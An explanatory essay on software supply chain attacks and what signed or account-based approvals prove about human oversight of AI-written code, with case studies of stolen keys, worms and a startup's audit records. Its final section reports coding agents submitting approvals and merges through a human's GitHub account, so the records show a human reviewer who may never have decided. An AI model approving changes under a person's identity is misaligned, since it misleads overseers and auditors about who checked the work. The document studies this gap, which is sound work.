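# What software supply chain attacks show about signed human approval of AI-generated changes

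## What a signed approval is and what it is meant to show

A signed approval is a record that a named person accepted a specific change to a piece of software. A cryptographic signature or a logged-in account protects the record, so an outsider cannot easily alter it or put another person's name to it. Software teams have kept such records for decades because software goes through many stages before people run it: programmers write it, volunteers and companies supply components, build systems produce the finished product, and sites distribute it. Engineers call this sequence the software supply chain. An attacker who secretly adds code at any stage can reach everyone further down the chain, and approvals and signatures are among the main defences.

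Coding agents are AI systems that write code and run commands. An organisation that lets them write its software often has a person approve changes before accepting them, and also presents the record of that approval as proof of human oversight. Knowing whose key or account accepted a change is enough to keep strangers out, but oversight also requires that the person understood the change and could have refused it.

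The volume of code passing through this step has grown quickly. In Google's *Cloud Next '26* (2026), chief executive Sundar Pichai said that 75% of the company's new code was "AI-generated and approved by engineers", up from 50% the previous autumn. The share in 2024 was 25%, according to Semafor's *Google CEO says 75% of company's new code is AI-generated* (2026). Pichai did not describe what an engineer does before approving the code. Anthropic (2026), which makes the Claude models, reported merging about 2,500 changes a day in May 2026 and more than 30,000 a day in September. The company's chart, reproduced with annotations in Willison's *Redesigning source control at Anthropic* (2026), peaks at 30,401 on 9 September, so the September figure looks closer to a busiest day than to an average. Even so, people can keep approving changes at such a rate only if each approval takes less time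 or if software takes over part of the approving.

### How a digital signature works

A digital signature lets anyone check who signed a piece of data and whether the data has changed since. NIST's *Digital Signature Standard (DSS)* (2023), the US government's specification, bases signatures on a pair of mathematically linked keys. The owner keeps the private key secret and can give the public key to anyone.

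To sign a file, the owner's computer runs it through a hash function, which reduces data of any length to a short string called a hash (256 bits in the widely used SHA-256). Changing even one byte of the file produces a different hash. The computer then combines the hash with the private key to produce the signature. The recipient's computer hashes the file it received and uses the public key to check whether the signature matches that hash.

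RSA, one of the three algorithms that NIST approves, gives an idea of the mathematics. The public key is a pair of numbers (n, e), where n is the product of two secret primes, p and q. The private key contains a further number, d. The key's owner chooses e and d so that raising a number to the power d and then to the power e, keeping only the remainder after division by n, gives back the original number. If h is the hash of the file, padded to about the length of n, then in simplified form

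signature: s = h^d mod n

verification: s^e mod n = h

The verifier computes h from the file itself, so a signature copied from another file fails the test. Anyone who could factor n into p and q could calculate d and sign any file, which is why NIST requires n to be at least 2,048 bits long.

A signature can pass the mathematical check without showing whose key made it. NIST calls that check verification and distinguishes it from validation, which also requires assurance of the signer's identity and of their possession of the private key at the time of signing. Without that assurance, in NIST's example, anyone could generate a pair of keys, sign a message and claim to be the President of the United States. The usual remedy is a certificate, a file in which a trusted organisation vouches that a public key belongs to a particular person or company.

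A valid signature proves that someone able to use this private key applied it to exactly these bytes. NIST goes further and treats a validated signature as showing that the key's owner signed. That inference is sound only while nobody else can use the key, so NIST makes the security of the whole system depend on keeping private keys secret. A program may also do the signing, since a computer with access to the key can sign thousands of files while the key's owner is away.

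The standard gives signatures a further purpose, non-repudiation: the signer cannot easily deny later that they signed. This establishes who answers for a change, but not whether they understood it. *Agentic process evidence* (Kainan and Hershman, 2026), a proposal from the software company JFrog for signed logs of what coding agents do, makes a similar distinction. A valid signature shows that a particular signer produced a payload and that nobody has changed it since, but the payload may still be false or leave out something that matters.

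### The forms an approval takes

Most teams keep their code in Git, which stores a project's history as a series of commits. Each commit is a saved change with an author's name, a date and a message, and Git accepts whatever name the user has typed into its settings. A signed commit also has a signature made with a private key. The UK Home Office's *SEGAS-00009 Signing code commits* requires signed commits for all the department's code, because a commit can otherwise carry the name of someone who had nothing to do with it. The aim is accountability, and the signature is primarily a claim of authorship. It amounts to an approval when the signer is accepting somebody else's work, for instance by signing the commit that merges it.

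The signing key doesn't have to be the developer's own. GitHub, a platform where teams host and review code, uses its own key to sign commits that people make through its website, and these commits count as verified under the rules in GitHub's *About commit signature verification*. The signature shows that GitHub accepted the commit from a logged-in account, but not who was using the account.

A pull request approval comes closer to what people usually mean by human review. A pull request is a proposed change that others can inspect before it joins the main code. *Who Approved This?* (Manji, 2026), a study of one startup's records, describes a GitHub approval as an account, a revision, a state and a time. The revision is one exact version of the code, identified by a hash. The reviewer doesn't need a signing key, because GitHub vouches that the approval came from the reviewer's account. The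 state, such as "approved", has no room for conditions. One engineer at the startup approved two agent-built changes on the written condition that a certain fix go in too. GitHub recorded two ordinary approvals, and both changes went into the code without the fix.

The reviewer can also be an AI. Since September 2026, administrators have been able to let GitHub's AI reviewer, Copilot, submit approvals that count towards the number a project requires, according to GitHub's *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests* (2026). The option is off by default, and administrators can restrict it to certain files.

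Later, a maintainer (a person with the right to accept changes or publish releases) gives the release approval, which lets a particular version go out. One release may contain dozens of changes, and the person who approves it may have read none of them. The finished program then usually receives a signature backed by a code-signing certificate. A certification authority checks that a company is what it claims to be and issues a certificate that ties the company's name to a public key. The company signs its programs with the matching private key, and customers' computers check the signature at installation. The signature normally identifies the company but not the employees who made each decision.

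A contributor adds a "Signed-off-by" line, with a name and an email address, at the end of a commit message to declare that they have the right to submit the code. The Linux kernel project lets only humans add it. Despite its wording, the line is not a signature in any of these senses. It is plain text that involves no key, and anyone can type another person's name.

### Why auditors ask for approvals

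Companies keep these records partly because customers want evidence of control. A SOC 2 report is an independent auditor's opinion on how well a service company protects its systems and data, and business customers often ask for one before they share confidential data. The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants' *2017 Trust Services Criteria for Security, Availability, Processing Integrity, Confidentiality, and Privacy* (2020) sets out the criteria for these reports. Criterion CC8.1, on change management, requires a company to authorise, document, test and approve changes to its software, among other steps. An accompanying "point of focus" describes a process for approving changes before they take effect, though auditors need not assess every point of focus. Neither passage requires a second person, a signature or a human approver.

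*Trust Services Criteria (TSCs) for SOC 2 Reports* (Colby, 2023) explains that the AICPA revised the points of focus in 2022 but not the criteria themselves. The revision did encourage companies to involve a second person. *Key Updates to Trust Services Criteria for SOC 2 Reports*, which the audit firm Wolf & Company wrote for its clients, stresses the separation of duties, so that nobody approves or tests their own work. Requiring someone other than the author to approve each pull request is a convenient way to demonstrate this separation, because the platform enforces the rule and stores the result.

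Manji's company, Bashi AI, took that route. The London startup analyses confidential financial documents for credit funds and was preparing for a SOC 2 audit. Manji reads CC8.1 as leaving the choice of evidence open, and the company chose approvals by someone other than the change's author. An auditor can then ask who approved a change, whether the approved version is the one merged, whether the tests passed first, whether anything bypassed the process, and who merged the change. GitHub has a field relevant to each question, but there are gaps. It records the account that approved a change, whether a person or an agent was using it, and it shows the current protection settings but not last month's. No auditor had yet assessed Bashi AI's evidence when Manji wrote, so it is unclear how one would treat those gaps.

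### A 300-line change from proposal to release

Suppose a developer asks a coding agent to limit how often a customer can request a password reset. The agent changes 300 lines in nine files: the new logic, tests for it, some settings, and one line that adds an outside component. It runs the tests, saves its work as a commit and opens a pull request with a summary.

The company keeps its main code on a protected branch, a version of the code that the platform changes only when set rules are met. The company requires passing tests and one approval from somebody other than the author. A maintainer opens the pull request in her browser, where the platform shows added lines in green and deleted lines in red. She reads some or all of it and presses the approve button. The platform ties her approval to the hash of that revision. If the agent then adds another commit, the hash changes, and a platform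 configured to do so cancels the approval and waits for a new one. Otherwise the change merges.

The build pipeline, an automated system that turns source code into the published program, now fetches the merged revision, downloads the outside components and assembles the package. It also produces an attestation, a signed statement about software. In the common in-toto format, as Kainan and Hershman describe it, an attestation names its subject, normally with a hash, and contains claims of a declared type about it. A package's provenance is an attestation of where, how and from which source a system built it. Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts (SLSA) is an industry framework that grades such safeguards in two tracks, each with increasingly strict levels. The Source track covers whether an accepted revision reflects what the producer intended, whether it went through the expected steps,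 and whether anyone altered it afterwards. The Build track covers whether the package was built from that revision in the intended way. SLSA does not cover the quality of the code or producers who deliberately publish malicious software.

Finally, the pipeline signs the package with the company's code-signing key, a release manager approves publication, and customers install the update. The 300 lines now have several cryptographic signatures, and machines may well have made all of them. The commit was signed with a key on the developer's computer or by the platform, and the pipeline signed the provenance and the package. The two human decisions, to accept the change and to release it, are recorded as database entries, and the only evidence for them is that somebody was logged in.

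Real records look much the same. Manji traced a typical agent-assisted pull request at Bashi AI that changed 922 lines. The required test passed. A script then added a commit to bring the change up to date with the main code, an engineer's account approved that final revision, and the test passed again. The technical lead's account merged the change 0.7 minutes later. The steps were in the right order and on the right revision, but GitHub's record does not show who decided to approve or merge the change.

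### Six conditions for oversight

For the maintainer's approval to amount to oversight of the 300 lines, six things have to be true:

1. Only the maintainer can use her key or account.
2. A person made the decision, not an agent, and could have decided the other way.
3. That person is loyal to the project, and nobody has deceived her.
4. What she saw is what her approval covers.
5. She paid enough attention to detect a fault if there was one.
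6. The software that ships is the software she approved.

Any one of these can fail while the other five hold, and the signatures will still verify. An attacker needs only one failure, so a company that spends its whole budget on protecting keys may have done little about a reviewer who approves everything.

Someone who steals a maintainer's private key can make signatures that no test can distinguish from hers. When an approval is tied to an account, the equivalent secrets are her password and her access tokens, which are strings that let their holder act as the account without logging in again. A developer may also deliberately give a coding agent a token so that it can open pull requests, and the same token may let it approve them. The approval would then carry the developer's name even though she may never have seen the change.

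Cryptography cannot show whether a person is loyal. SLSA lists an attack on SushiSwap, a cryptocurrency project, in which a contractor with legitimate access to the code added a change that redirected funds to the contractor. SLSA suggests a second reviewer, which helps if that reviewer is honest and hard to fool. Problems are harder for a reviewer to spot when an agent writes the code, because the summary and tests the reviewer relies on come from the same system. If the agent misunderstood the task or someone manipulated it, the code, summary and tests can all be wrong in the same way.

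An approval applies to a hash, which no human can read. The maintainer instead reads the change as displayed on a web page, which may not match what the hash identifies. Even an accurate display can make a large change look small. The new component takes up one of the 300 lines but may bring in many thousands of lines that strangers wrote. There is also hardly any record of how carefully she read, because the platform stores the time of approval but not how long she spent or which files she opened. How much attention is enough also depends on the fault. A reader who would spot a missing limit on password resets might well miss a weakness that somebody had carefully hidden.

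Approving the right bytes helps only if those bytes determine what runs. *When the Approved File Is Unchanged* (2026) examines approvals that cover a single file, identified by its location and SHA-256 hash. A deployment file often refers to other files that set permissions or policies. If somebody edits one of those after the approval, the deployment behaves differently, but the approved file still matches its hash. In one of the paper's tests, on the policy settings of a public code project, such an edit lowered the number of human approvals required for high-risk changes from one to zero. Tying the approval to every file in the project would close this gap, but then any later edit, even a trivial one, would cancel the approval and require another human review.

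## Stolen keys and stolen accounts

A signed approval identifies the right person only if nobody else can use her key or account. Attackers seldom get around this by breaking the cryptography. The Flame malware of 2012 is a famous exception. Its makers exploited a weakness in MD5, an old hash function, to pass off their code as a Windows update. Microsoft stopped accepting MD5 certificates the following year, and *Understanding the Status and Strategies of the Code Signing Abuse Ecosystem* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes such forgeries as largely impractical now. It is much easier to get hold of a real key or an account that can already approve changes.

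### How outsiders come to sign as somebody else

The simplest method is to copy the key. A developer's private key is often a file on her computer, and malware running under her login can read whatever she can read. If a passphrase protects the file, the malware can record it when she types it. The original file stays in place, so she has no reason to suspect a theft. The thief can then sign from another computer for as long as others trust the key.

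An attacker who controls a developer's computer can use a signing key even if the key never leaves the device that holds it, because the attacker's program can request a signature just as the developer's own tools do. Some malware gets signed without requesting a signature at all. Induc, first found in 2009, infected computers that had the programming tool Delphi and altered the files Delphi used to build programs. Developers then unknowingly built the malicious code into their own programs, signed them with their own keys and distributed them. Kim, Kwon and Dumitras, in *Certified Malware* (2017), counted 93,016 infected machines in their data, of which only 180 belonged to Delphi developers.

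Thieves can also steal an access token instead of a key. When a developer logs in to a platform such as GitHub, it asks for her password and usually for a second factor, such as a code from her phone. It then issues a token, which her browser or command-line tool sends with every later request. The second factor protects only the login, so anyone who copies the token afterwards can take over a session that has already passed the check. The Hacker News (2026) described malware that spread through Open VSX, a registry of code editor extensions, and searched developers' machines for the tokens of GitHub and of npm, the main registry of JavaScript packages.

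A thief can approve pull requests with a developer's stolen token if it has sufficient permissions, but not with her signing key alone. GitHub signs the commits that people make through its website, so an intruder in a developer's browser session can also create verified commits in her name without any of her keys.

### Stolen code-signing certificates

Stuxnet, a worm discovered in 2010, damaged uranium-enrichment centrifuges in Iran. Its device drivers, the programs through which Windows controls hardware, had valid signatures from two Taiwanese semiconductor companies. According to Kim and colleagues, someone had stolen both companies' private keys, probably by breaking into their networks. The signatures helped the worm get past Windows' protections and antivirus software, which treated the drivers as products of reputable manufacturers.

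Kim and colleagues measured how common signed malware was. For some time it had looked like a speciality of state attackers, such as the one widely believed to be behind Stuxnet. They searched antivirus reports from 10.9 million computers running Symantec's products for signed files that at least 20 antivirus programs flagged as malicious. After they removed adware and other merely unwanted software, 325 files remained. Of these, 189 had signatures that matched their contents, made with 111 different certificates. The earliest dated from 2003, seven years before Stuxnet was discovered.

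The researchers inferred how attackers had obtained each certificate from the other files signed with it. A criminal who tricks a certification authority into issuing a certificate has little reason to sign harmless software with it, so a mix of harmless and malicious files suggests that both a legitimate owner and a thief used the key. Based on this test and a manual inspection, 72 of the 111 certificates had probably been compromised. Another 27 had been issued to people who impersonated a real company or set up a shell company, and three belonged to developers whose machines were infected with the Induc malware.

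The inference is plausible but imperfect. The researchers emailed 23 certificate owners, and eight replied. All eight confirmed that the certificate was theirs. Five had not known of any abuse, and two of the eight insisted that the antivirus programs were wrong about the files. One company said that all its developers had access to the machines that stored its signing keys.

Of the 136 files with defective signatures, 101 carried a signature that belonged to a different file, which suggests that the attackers had copied it from legitimate software. A copied signature fails verification, but this protects users only if their software performs the check. The researchers added copied signatures to five known ransomware samples and tested the altered files on dozens of antivirus products. Thirty-four products that had recognised the original ransomware missed at least one of the altered versions.

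Zhao and colleagues repeated the exercise on a far larger scale, with 3.2 million signed malicious files, most of them from after 2017. They confirmed 284 cases of stolen keys from the reasons that certification authorities give for cancelling certificates. This is certainly an undercount, because the authorities gave no usable reason for the great majority of the certificates. Malware signed with a stolen key went undetected for an average of 66 days after signing, compared with 25 days when the attacker had obtained a certificate under a stolen identity. About 78% of the stolen certificates were still used to sign harmless software after the theft, so their owners evidently had not noticed it.

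### The Microsoft key that should have expired

Signing keys protect logins as well as software. When a user logs in, Microsoft's systems issue a signed access token, and the mail service accepts the token if its signature is valid. In 2023 a group that Microsoft calls Storm-0558, which is associated with China, had one of the private keys used to sign these tokens, so it could create its own without stealing anyone's password or second factor. The group read the mail of 22 organisations and more than 500 people, including the US Commerce Secretary, Gina Raimondo, according to Industrial Cyber's *CSRB reports Microsoft Exchange breach by Storm-0558, urges security reforms* (2024).

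The US Cyber Safety Review Board, a government body that investigated major security incidents, found a long series of mistakes. Microsoft had created the key in 2016 for consumer accounts, but a flaw in how its mail service checked tokens made the key work for organisations too. Lawfare noted that the key should have expired in March 2021 but still worked two years later. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Cyber Safety Review Board Report Slams Microsoft Security Failures*, this was because Microsoft had replaced these keys by hand, at irregular intervals, and stopped in 2021 after the procedure contributed to a major cloud outage. It also had no automatic alert to warn staff about old keys still in use.

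The Board concluded that the intrusion was "preventable and should never have occurred" (quoted in Schneier, 2024, *US Cyber Safety Review Board on the 2023 Microsoft Exchange Hack*) and that Microsoft's security culture was inadequate. It also criticised the company for taking too long to correct inaccurate public statements about the cause. Microsoft still could not show how the group had obtained the key. According to the security company Duo, the operation may have begun in 2021, when the group compromised a Microsoft engineer's device.

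Regularly replacing keys, which engineers call rotation, helps because a company may never learn that a key was stolen. If Microsoft had retired the key on schedule and made its servers reject it, a copy taken in 2021 would have been useless in 2023. The incident also shows that an approval tied to an account depends on the platform's keys as well as the approver's own credentials. Someone who holds the platform's key can act as a maintainer even if she guards her password and phone perfectly.

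### Worms that spread through maintainers' accounts

Shai-Hulud is a family of worms that first spread through npm in September 2025. When a developer installed an infected package, the worm searched her computer for credentials. If it found an npm token, it published infected versions of the packages she maintained and stole more tokens from people who installed them. npm recorded each of these releases as the maintainer's own. Rules about pull requests and reviewers didn't stop the worm, because it used the token to publish straight to the registry without proposing a change to the source code.

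Datadog Security Labs found that the malware's targets include cloud passwords, the keys developers use to log in to servers, settings files for several package registries and histories of typed commands. The worm also extracts the login stored by GitHub's command-line tool. It targets configuration files for AI coding tools as well, because these often contain credentials for the services an agent may use. In August 2026, almost a year after the first worm, a single compromised GitHub account was enough to cause a new outbreak across hundreds of packages, according to *GitHub Account Breach Fuels Shai-Hulud npm Supply Chain Attack* (Underhill, 2026).

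Two months later, on 19 October 2026, an attacker logged in as a developer at the French cloud company OVHcloud, which publishes a command-line tool for its customers on GitHub. The attacker replaced the program files in five existing releases of the tool with versions that stole secrets from the user's disk. Citing the company's chief executive, Octave Klaba, Markovic (2026) reports in *Info-stealing malware slipped into OVHcloud CLI releases on GitHub* that the files stayed online for 94 minutes, until a customer complained.

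The attacker bypassed OVHcloud's build pipeline and tests by leaving the source code alone and building the malicious program on a separate computer. GitHub has an option that makes releases immutable, but OVHcloud had not switched it on, and the developer's account had permission to alter releases. Customers who asked for an existing version, such as 0.12.0, received new contents under an old version number that appeared fixed. Customers were safe if they built the tool from source or used the Docker image, a ready-to-run package that OVHcloud distributed separately.

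The attacker may have had access to the account for months. OpenSourceMalware, a threat intelligence platform, found that somebody had tampered with several of the developer's personal projects in March 2026, seven months earlier. Its analysts infer that the two events are connected but don't claim to have proved it. If they are right, any approval given from the account in the meantime is open to doubt, because the approval itself wouldn't show whether the developer or the intruder gave it.

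*OVHcloud CLI Supply Chain Compromise* (Bisi, 2026) reports that a customer discovered and reported the attack because he had recorded the genuine file's hash in his build system, which detected that the new download was different. Such a hash helps only if it comes from somewhere the intruder cannot reach. Many projects publish a list of hashes next to their downloads, but Bisi points out that this is weak protection here, because an intruder who can replace the program can usually replace the list too.

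### What each way of holding a key leaves exposed

Certification authorities responded to key theft by asking for better storage. Rules that the industry announced in 2016 required publishers to keep code-signing keys on secure hardware. Kim and colleagues examined the policies of the ten largest authorities and found that only one complied. Zhao and colleagues list hardware storage as a notable improvement since then. Hardware storage makes a key very hard to copy, but an attacker can still sign with the key while it stays on the device.

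| How the developer holds the credential | What theft or compromise still allows |
|---|---|
| Key in a file | A thief who copies the file, and the passphrase if there is one, can sign anything from any computer until others stop trusting the key. |
| Key on a hardware token that requires a touch | Nobody can copy the key. Malware can submit a file of its own and wait for the owner's touch. Someone who steals the device can touch it too, unless it also has a PIN. |
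| Key on a hardware token that requires a PIN | Someone who steals only the device cannot use it. Malware can record the PIN, or sign repeatedly while the device stays unlocked, if no touch is necessary. |
| Session or access token | A thief can do whatever the token permits, from any computer and with no second factor, until the token expires or somebody cancels it. |
| Short-lived certificate with a temporary key | A stolen key works for a few minutes. An attacker who controls the owner's login can keep requesting new certificates. |

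A hardware token that requires both a PIN and a touch blocks most remote attacks, because a remote intruder cannot touch the device. It also limits how many signatures malware can obtain, since each needs a separate touch. The touch proves that someone was present, but not what that person meant to approve. A typical token has no screen and receives only a hash, so it blinks the same way for the developer's own commit and for a file that malware has substituted. If she has just told her computer to sign something, she will expect the blinking and touch the device.

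Many signatures can't depend on a person touching a hardware key. A build server that publishes software overnight needs a key or token that works unattended, and anyone who takes over the server can use that key or token too. Hardware protection helps most with keys that a person uses deliberately and infrequently, such as a release manager's. It helps much less when a developer's tools sign dozens of commits a day, or when a coding agent works under her login.

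### Signing without a permanent key

Sigstore, an open-source project that several package registries use, tries to avoid the storage problem by giving developers nothing to store. Its method goes by the name "keyless" signing, although it does involve a key, which exists only briefly. A developer who wants to sign a package goes through the following steps, most of which her computer performs automatically:

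1. Her computer generates a new pair of keys for this one signature.
2. She logs in with an identity provider, such as Google or GitHub. The provider issues an identity token, a short signed statement that she controls a particular account or email address.
3. The computer sends the identity token and the new public key to Sigstore's certification authority, and proves that it has the matching private key. The authority checks the token and issues a certificate that ties her email address to the public key for ten minutes.
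4. The computer hashes the package, signs the hash with the private key and then deletes that key.
5. It submits the signature, the certificate and the hash to a public log, to which anyone can add entries but from which nobody can remove them unnoticed. A trusted timestamp shows that the signing took place within the ten minutes.

A user who downloads the package checks that the signature matches the certificate, that the timestamp falls within the ten-minute limit, and that the log contains the entry. The user also has to know whose signature to expect. A certificate for an attacker's email address is valid too, so software that accepts any Sigstore signature would accept the attacker's.

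This stops a thief from using a copied key for years, as happened with many of the certificates in the Windows studies, but it moves the danger to the developer's login. Anyone who takes over her account with the identity provider can obtain a genuine certificate in her name, and so can malware that captures an identity token before it expires. Users also have to trust the identity provider and Sigstore's certificate authority, either of which could vouch for the wrong person. The Microsoft case shows that even a very large identity provider can lose control of a signing key.

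The owner of an ordinary code-signing key can't see what others sign with it, which is partly why so many victims in the Windows studies noticed nothing. Kim and colleagues proposed in 2017 that signing tools should report each use to the key's owner and that a public log should record signatures. Sigstore keeps such a log, which gives developers a chance to discover misuse. But the log only helps developers who watch it for entries under their own names, and by the time they see one, users may already have installed the package.

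A build pipeline can follow the same steps with no person involved. The hosting platform issues an identity token for the pipeline, and the certificate names the project and the automated procedure that ran. In the OVHcloud case, the intruder had a developer's account but never touched the pipeline, so customers who required a signature from the pipeline would have rejected the replaced files. But that signature would not be evidence of human approval, because no human took part in making it.

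### Cancelling a signature after a theft

Once a company discovers that somebody has its key, it asks the certification authority to revoke the certificate. The authority adds the certificate to a signed list, or reports it as revoked when a user's computer checks its status. This is fairly simple for a website, because a browser only has to check whether the certificate is good now. It is harder for software, because people install programs years after a company signed them, and a program shouldn't stop working merely because its certificate has since expired.

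Code signing deals with this through trusted timestamps. The company sends the hash of its program to a timestamping authority, which adds the current time and signs the result. Suppose that a certificate is valid from t_i to t_e, that the timestamp gives the time of signing as t, and that the certification authority later revokes the certificate with effect from t_r. Windows accepts the signature if

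t_i ≤ t ≤ t_e and t < t_r

The program thus remains valid after the certificate expires or is revoked, provided the company signed it before the expiry or revocation date. The same rule protects malware. If a thief signs a malicious program on 10 March and the company discovers the theft in June, a revocation date in June leaves the malware valid. A date of 10 March or earlier stops it, but also invalidates everything the company itself has signed since that date. Kim and colleagues found that the authority had backdated the revocation of one of the Stuxnet certificates to the day the malware was signed, which also invalidated the legitimate programs that the owner had signed from that day on.

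The authority often doesn't know when the theft took place. Of 1,354 revoked certificates that Zhao and colleagues could check against timestamped malware, 322 had a revocation date that was too late, which left 2,792 malicious files with valid signatures. In 941 cases the authority had cancelled everything the certificate had ever signed, as a precaution. *The Broken Shield* (Kim, Kwon and colleagues, 2018) found separate failures in the distribution of revocations, which left some computers trusting certificates that the authorities had already cancelled.

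Certificate authorities do not revoke most abused certificates. Zhao and colleagues found that authorities had revoked 2,072 of the 11,797 certificates that had signed malware, or 17.56%. The 2017 study found a rate of 24%, but that was 27 of 111 certificates from a different source, so the two figures are not evidence that revocation has become less common. Some abused certificates can no longer be revoked. A revocation list needs a signature from the authority that issued the certificate, and some authorities have to destroy their own signing keys when those expire. One large authority confirmed to the researchers that it could not revoke an abused certificate because its own issuing certificate had expired. Of the 9,725 unrevoked certificates, 3,789 were in this position or a similar one.

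Access tokens have no timestamps, and a platform can cancel one immediately, but finding them all is difficult. Bisi advises victims to cancel login sessions first and to work from a clean computer, because a thief who still has a session can undo a password change. Changing the password alone may not help, since many services leave existing sessions open. Cancelling a token also doesn't undo what the thief has already done. If a stolen account has approved pull requests, those approvals stay in the record, and somebody has to work out which ones the real developer gave.

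A small gap in this work can let an attacker keep access, as may have happened with Trivy, an open-source program from Aqua Security that searches software for known weaknesses. Thousands of projects run it automatically in their build pipelines. In late February 2026 an attacker exploited a badly configured pipeline in the Trivy project and stole the access token of an automated account. Aqua disclosed the theft on 1 March and began to replace its credentials. Trend Micro's *Your AI Gateway Was a Backdoor* (2026) quotes Aqua's own analysis that the replacement "wasn't atomic and attackers may have been privy to refreshed tokens". In other words, Aqua did not cancel all the old credentials in a single step before issuing new ones, so an intruder who still had access during the changeover could have obtained the replacements.

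On 19 March a criminal group known as TeamPCP used credentials that still worked to alter Trivy's releases. Many projects load Trivy by tag, a label such as a version number that points to a particular commit. The group redirected 76 of the 77 tags in one Trivy repository, and all seven in another, to commits that stole credentials. Projects that had approved a particular version of the scanner now ran different code under the same label. The real scan still ran after the malicious code and produced its normal output, so the projects' staff saw nothing unusual.

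Each batch of stolen credentials gave access to further projects. Within a day the group had released a worm that used stolen npm tokens much as Shai-Hulud had, and it infected 28 packages in less than a minute. On 24 March two malicious versions of LiteLLM appeared on PyPI, the main registry for Python packages. LiteLLM connects programs to AI models and is downloaded 3.4 million times a day. Trend Micro traces the access needed to publish these versions to the Trivy theft. The attacker uploaded them directly to PyPI, bypassing the project's normal release process on GitHub. PyPI withdrew them after about three hours, largely by luck, because a mistake in the malware made computers crash and led a researcher to investigate.

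Aqua had known about the original theft for more than two weeks before the attack, and had acted on it. By contrast, nobody had revoked the leaked LiteLLM master key that attackers used in October 2026 to steal GitHub tokens and publish a malicious package, according to The Hacker News' *Leaked LiteLLM Master Key Let Attackers Steal GitHub Tokens* (2026).

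## Approvals that AI agents submit through a person's account

An AI agent can submit approvals through a person's account even when nobody has stolen that person's credentials. A developer who runs a coding agent on her own computer often lets it use her login, and the agent can then approve, merge or sign as her. Defences against theft don't help, because she gave the agent access herself.

### How an agent comes to act as a person

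When a developer logs in to GitHub's command-line tool, the tool stores her access token on her computer. An agent she starts in the same terminal runs its commands as her. When the agent runs the command to approve a pull request, the tool sends her token, GitHub checks that the token is valid, and an approval appears under her name. The agent can merge pull requests the same way. If her computer signs commits automatically, it also signs the agent's commits with her key, unless the key is on a hardware device that requires her touch.

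A developer may get a chance to stop an agent from submitting an approval through her account. According to GitHub's *Application card* for its Copilot agents, the command-line agent needs explicit permission before it changes a file or runs a command. But developers find constant requests tiresome, and vendors offer ways to reduce them. GitHub (2026) has since released a mode in which a language model allows the requests it classes as clearly safe and sends the rest to the developer. GitHub's record of the approval looks the same whether or not she saw a request.

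### Matching GitHub's records to agent transcripts

Manji's study measured how often this happened at Bashi AI, the London startup preparing for a SOC 2 audit. Manji was the technical lead, and the company's two other engineers wrote and reviewed code. Manji ran many sessions of Claude Code, Anthropic's command-line coding agent, in parallel. An "orchestrator" session kept track of the work and merged finished changes. A "project-management" session reviewed the other engineers' pull requests and submitted approvals, and other sessions wrote code. No agent had its own account, so all the sessions used Manji's GitHub login, which also had permission to change the rules on protected branches.

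The study covers all 786 pull requests that the company merged between 21 July and 16 October 2026. The reviews, commits and test runs came from GitHub. Manji's computer held about 2,240 transcript files of agent sessions, but none from before 14 September, because Claude Code deletes them after about 30 days. Manji searched the transcripts for commands that approve or merge pull requests and matched each one to the event that followed on GitHub. The event had to come within ten minutes of a direct command, or within four hours of a script that waits for tests. A hand check of 30 random matches found one error, a merge credited to the wrong agent command.

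By Manji's count, agents had a part in at least 657 of the 786 pull requests, or 84%. Only 229 carried a marker, such as a line naming the agent as co-author. Manji inferred agent involvement in the other 428 because they came from the lead's account. Of these, 342 were recent enough to have transcripts, and an agent session had issued the opening command in 330. Another 63 pull requests came from a bot that updates outside components, and the study leaves these out of its main results.

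For each remaining merge, the study tests what Manji calls the core gate property. Let h be the final revision of the pull request and T the time of the merge:

1. Collect the approvals that accounts other than the author's submitted before T, leaving out any that the reviewer later replaced or GitHub dismissed.
2. *Approved* is true if at least one of these approvals names h.
3. Collect the runs of the required test on h that started before T.
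4. *Tested* is true if the latest of these runs succeeded and finished before T.
5. The merge has the property if *approved* and *tested* are both true.

GitHub enforces these conditions on protected branches, but the calculation doesn't depend on that enforcement. It also detects merges made while somebody had switched the rules off, or on branches where the rules never applied.

| Period in 2026 | Merges | Approved | Tested | Both |
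|---|---|---|---|---|
| Setup, to 27 September | 391 | 105 | 379 | 103 |
| Transition, 28 September to 2 October | 59 | 41 | 55 | 41 |
| Enforced, from 3 October, all branches | 273 | 267 | 267 | 267 |
| Enforced, main branch only | 263 | 263 | 263 | 263 |

During setup, administrators could merge without an approval, and usually did. In the transition week, the team worked under the rule but suspended it for individual merges. From 3 October, the rule stayed on, and every merge into the main branch had a prior approval from another account and a passing test, both on the exact revision merged.

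### The 71 approvals with no known decider

From 28 September to the end of the study, Manji's account approved 86 pull requests by colleagues, and the transcripts show that an agent session submitted all 86 approvals. For 71 of the 263 merges (27%), an approval of this kind was the only valid one. An auditor who looked only at GitHub would still see a valid approval for all 263. On 57 of the 71, the change itself also carried markers of an agent's work on the colleague's side. GitHub showed two people in agreement on these changes, although an agent had helped to build each one and an agent had submitted the approval. By the end of the study, 43 of the 71 changes were running in the company's live product.

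Manji made some of the decisions on these 71 changes personally and told a session to relay them, and left others to sessions with instructions to review the change as an adversary would. "I kept no record of which was which," Manji writes. The sessions reviewed the code before approving it, and most of the approvals went through a script that blocked approval unless every test on the exact revision had passed. Nobody can now determine whether Manji read any given change.

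The account that appears on an approval, the program that issued the command and the person who decided can thus be three different things. GitHub records the account, and a transcript, if it survives, can identify the program. Only a note made at the time can identify the person, and Bashi AI made none. Manji credits Chung and Hassan, who classified 29,585 agent pull requests in public projects, with noting earlier that logs record who carried out a merge but not who decided on it. If a company requires a second person to agree to each change, the account name on an approval is only indirect evidence that a second person did.

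The other 192 merges rested on approvals from the two engineers' accounts, and these may not be purely human either. Manji had no transcripts from the engineers' computers, but one engineer explained that review agents read the change, run the tests and draft the review, and the engineer then checks their findings and decides what to post. The engineer therefore decides mostly on the basis of what the agents noticed, and may miss whatever they missed.

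Shared accounts also confused the engineers. Manji asked two of them to rate statements about their reviews out of 5. They gave a 2 and a 3 to knowing whether a colleague or an agent prepared a pull request opened from the colleague's account, and a 3 and a 4 to reading and understanding every changed line of agent-built work. Both said that their reviews mattered when they tested a change against something outside the code on the screen. For example, one engineer ran a test five times locally and it failed three times, although the official run had passed. Answers from two people who report to the author are only illustrative, but they describe work that GitHub has no field to record.

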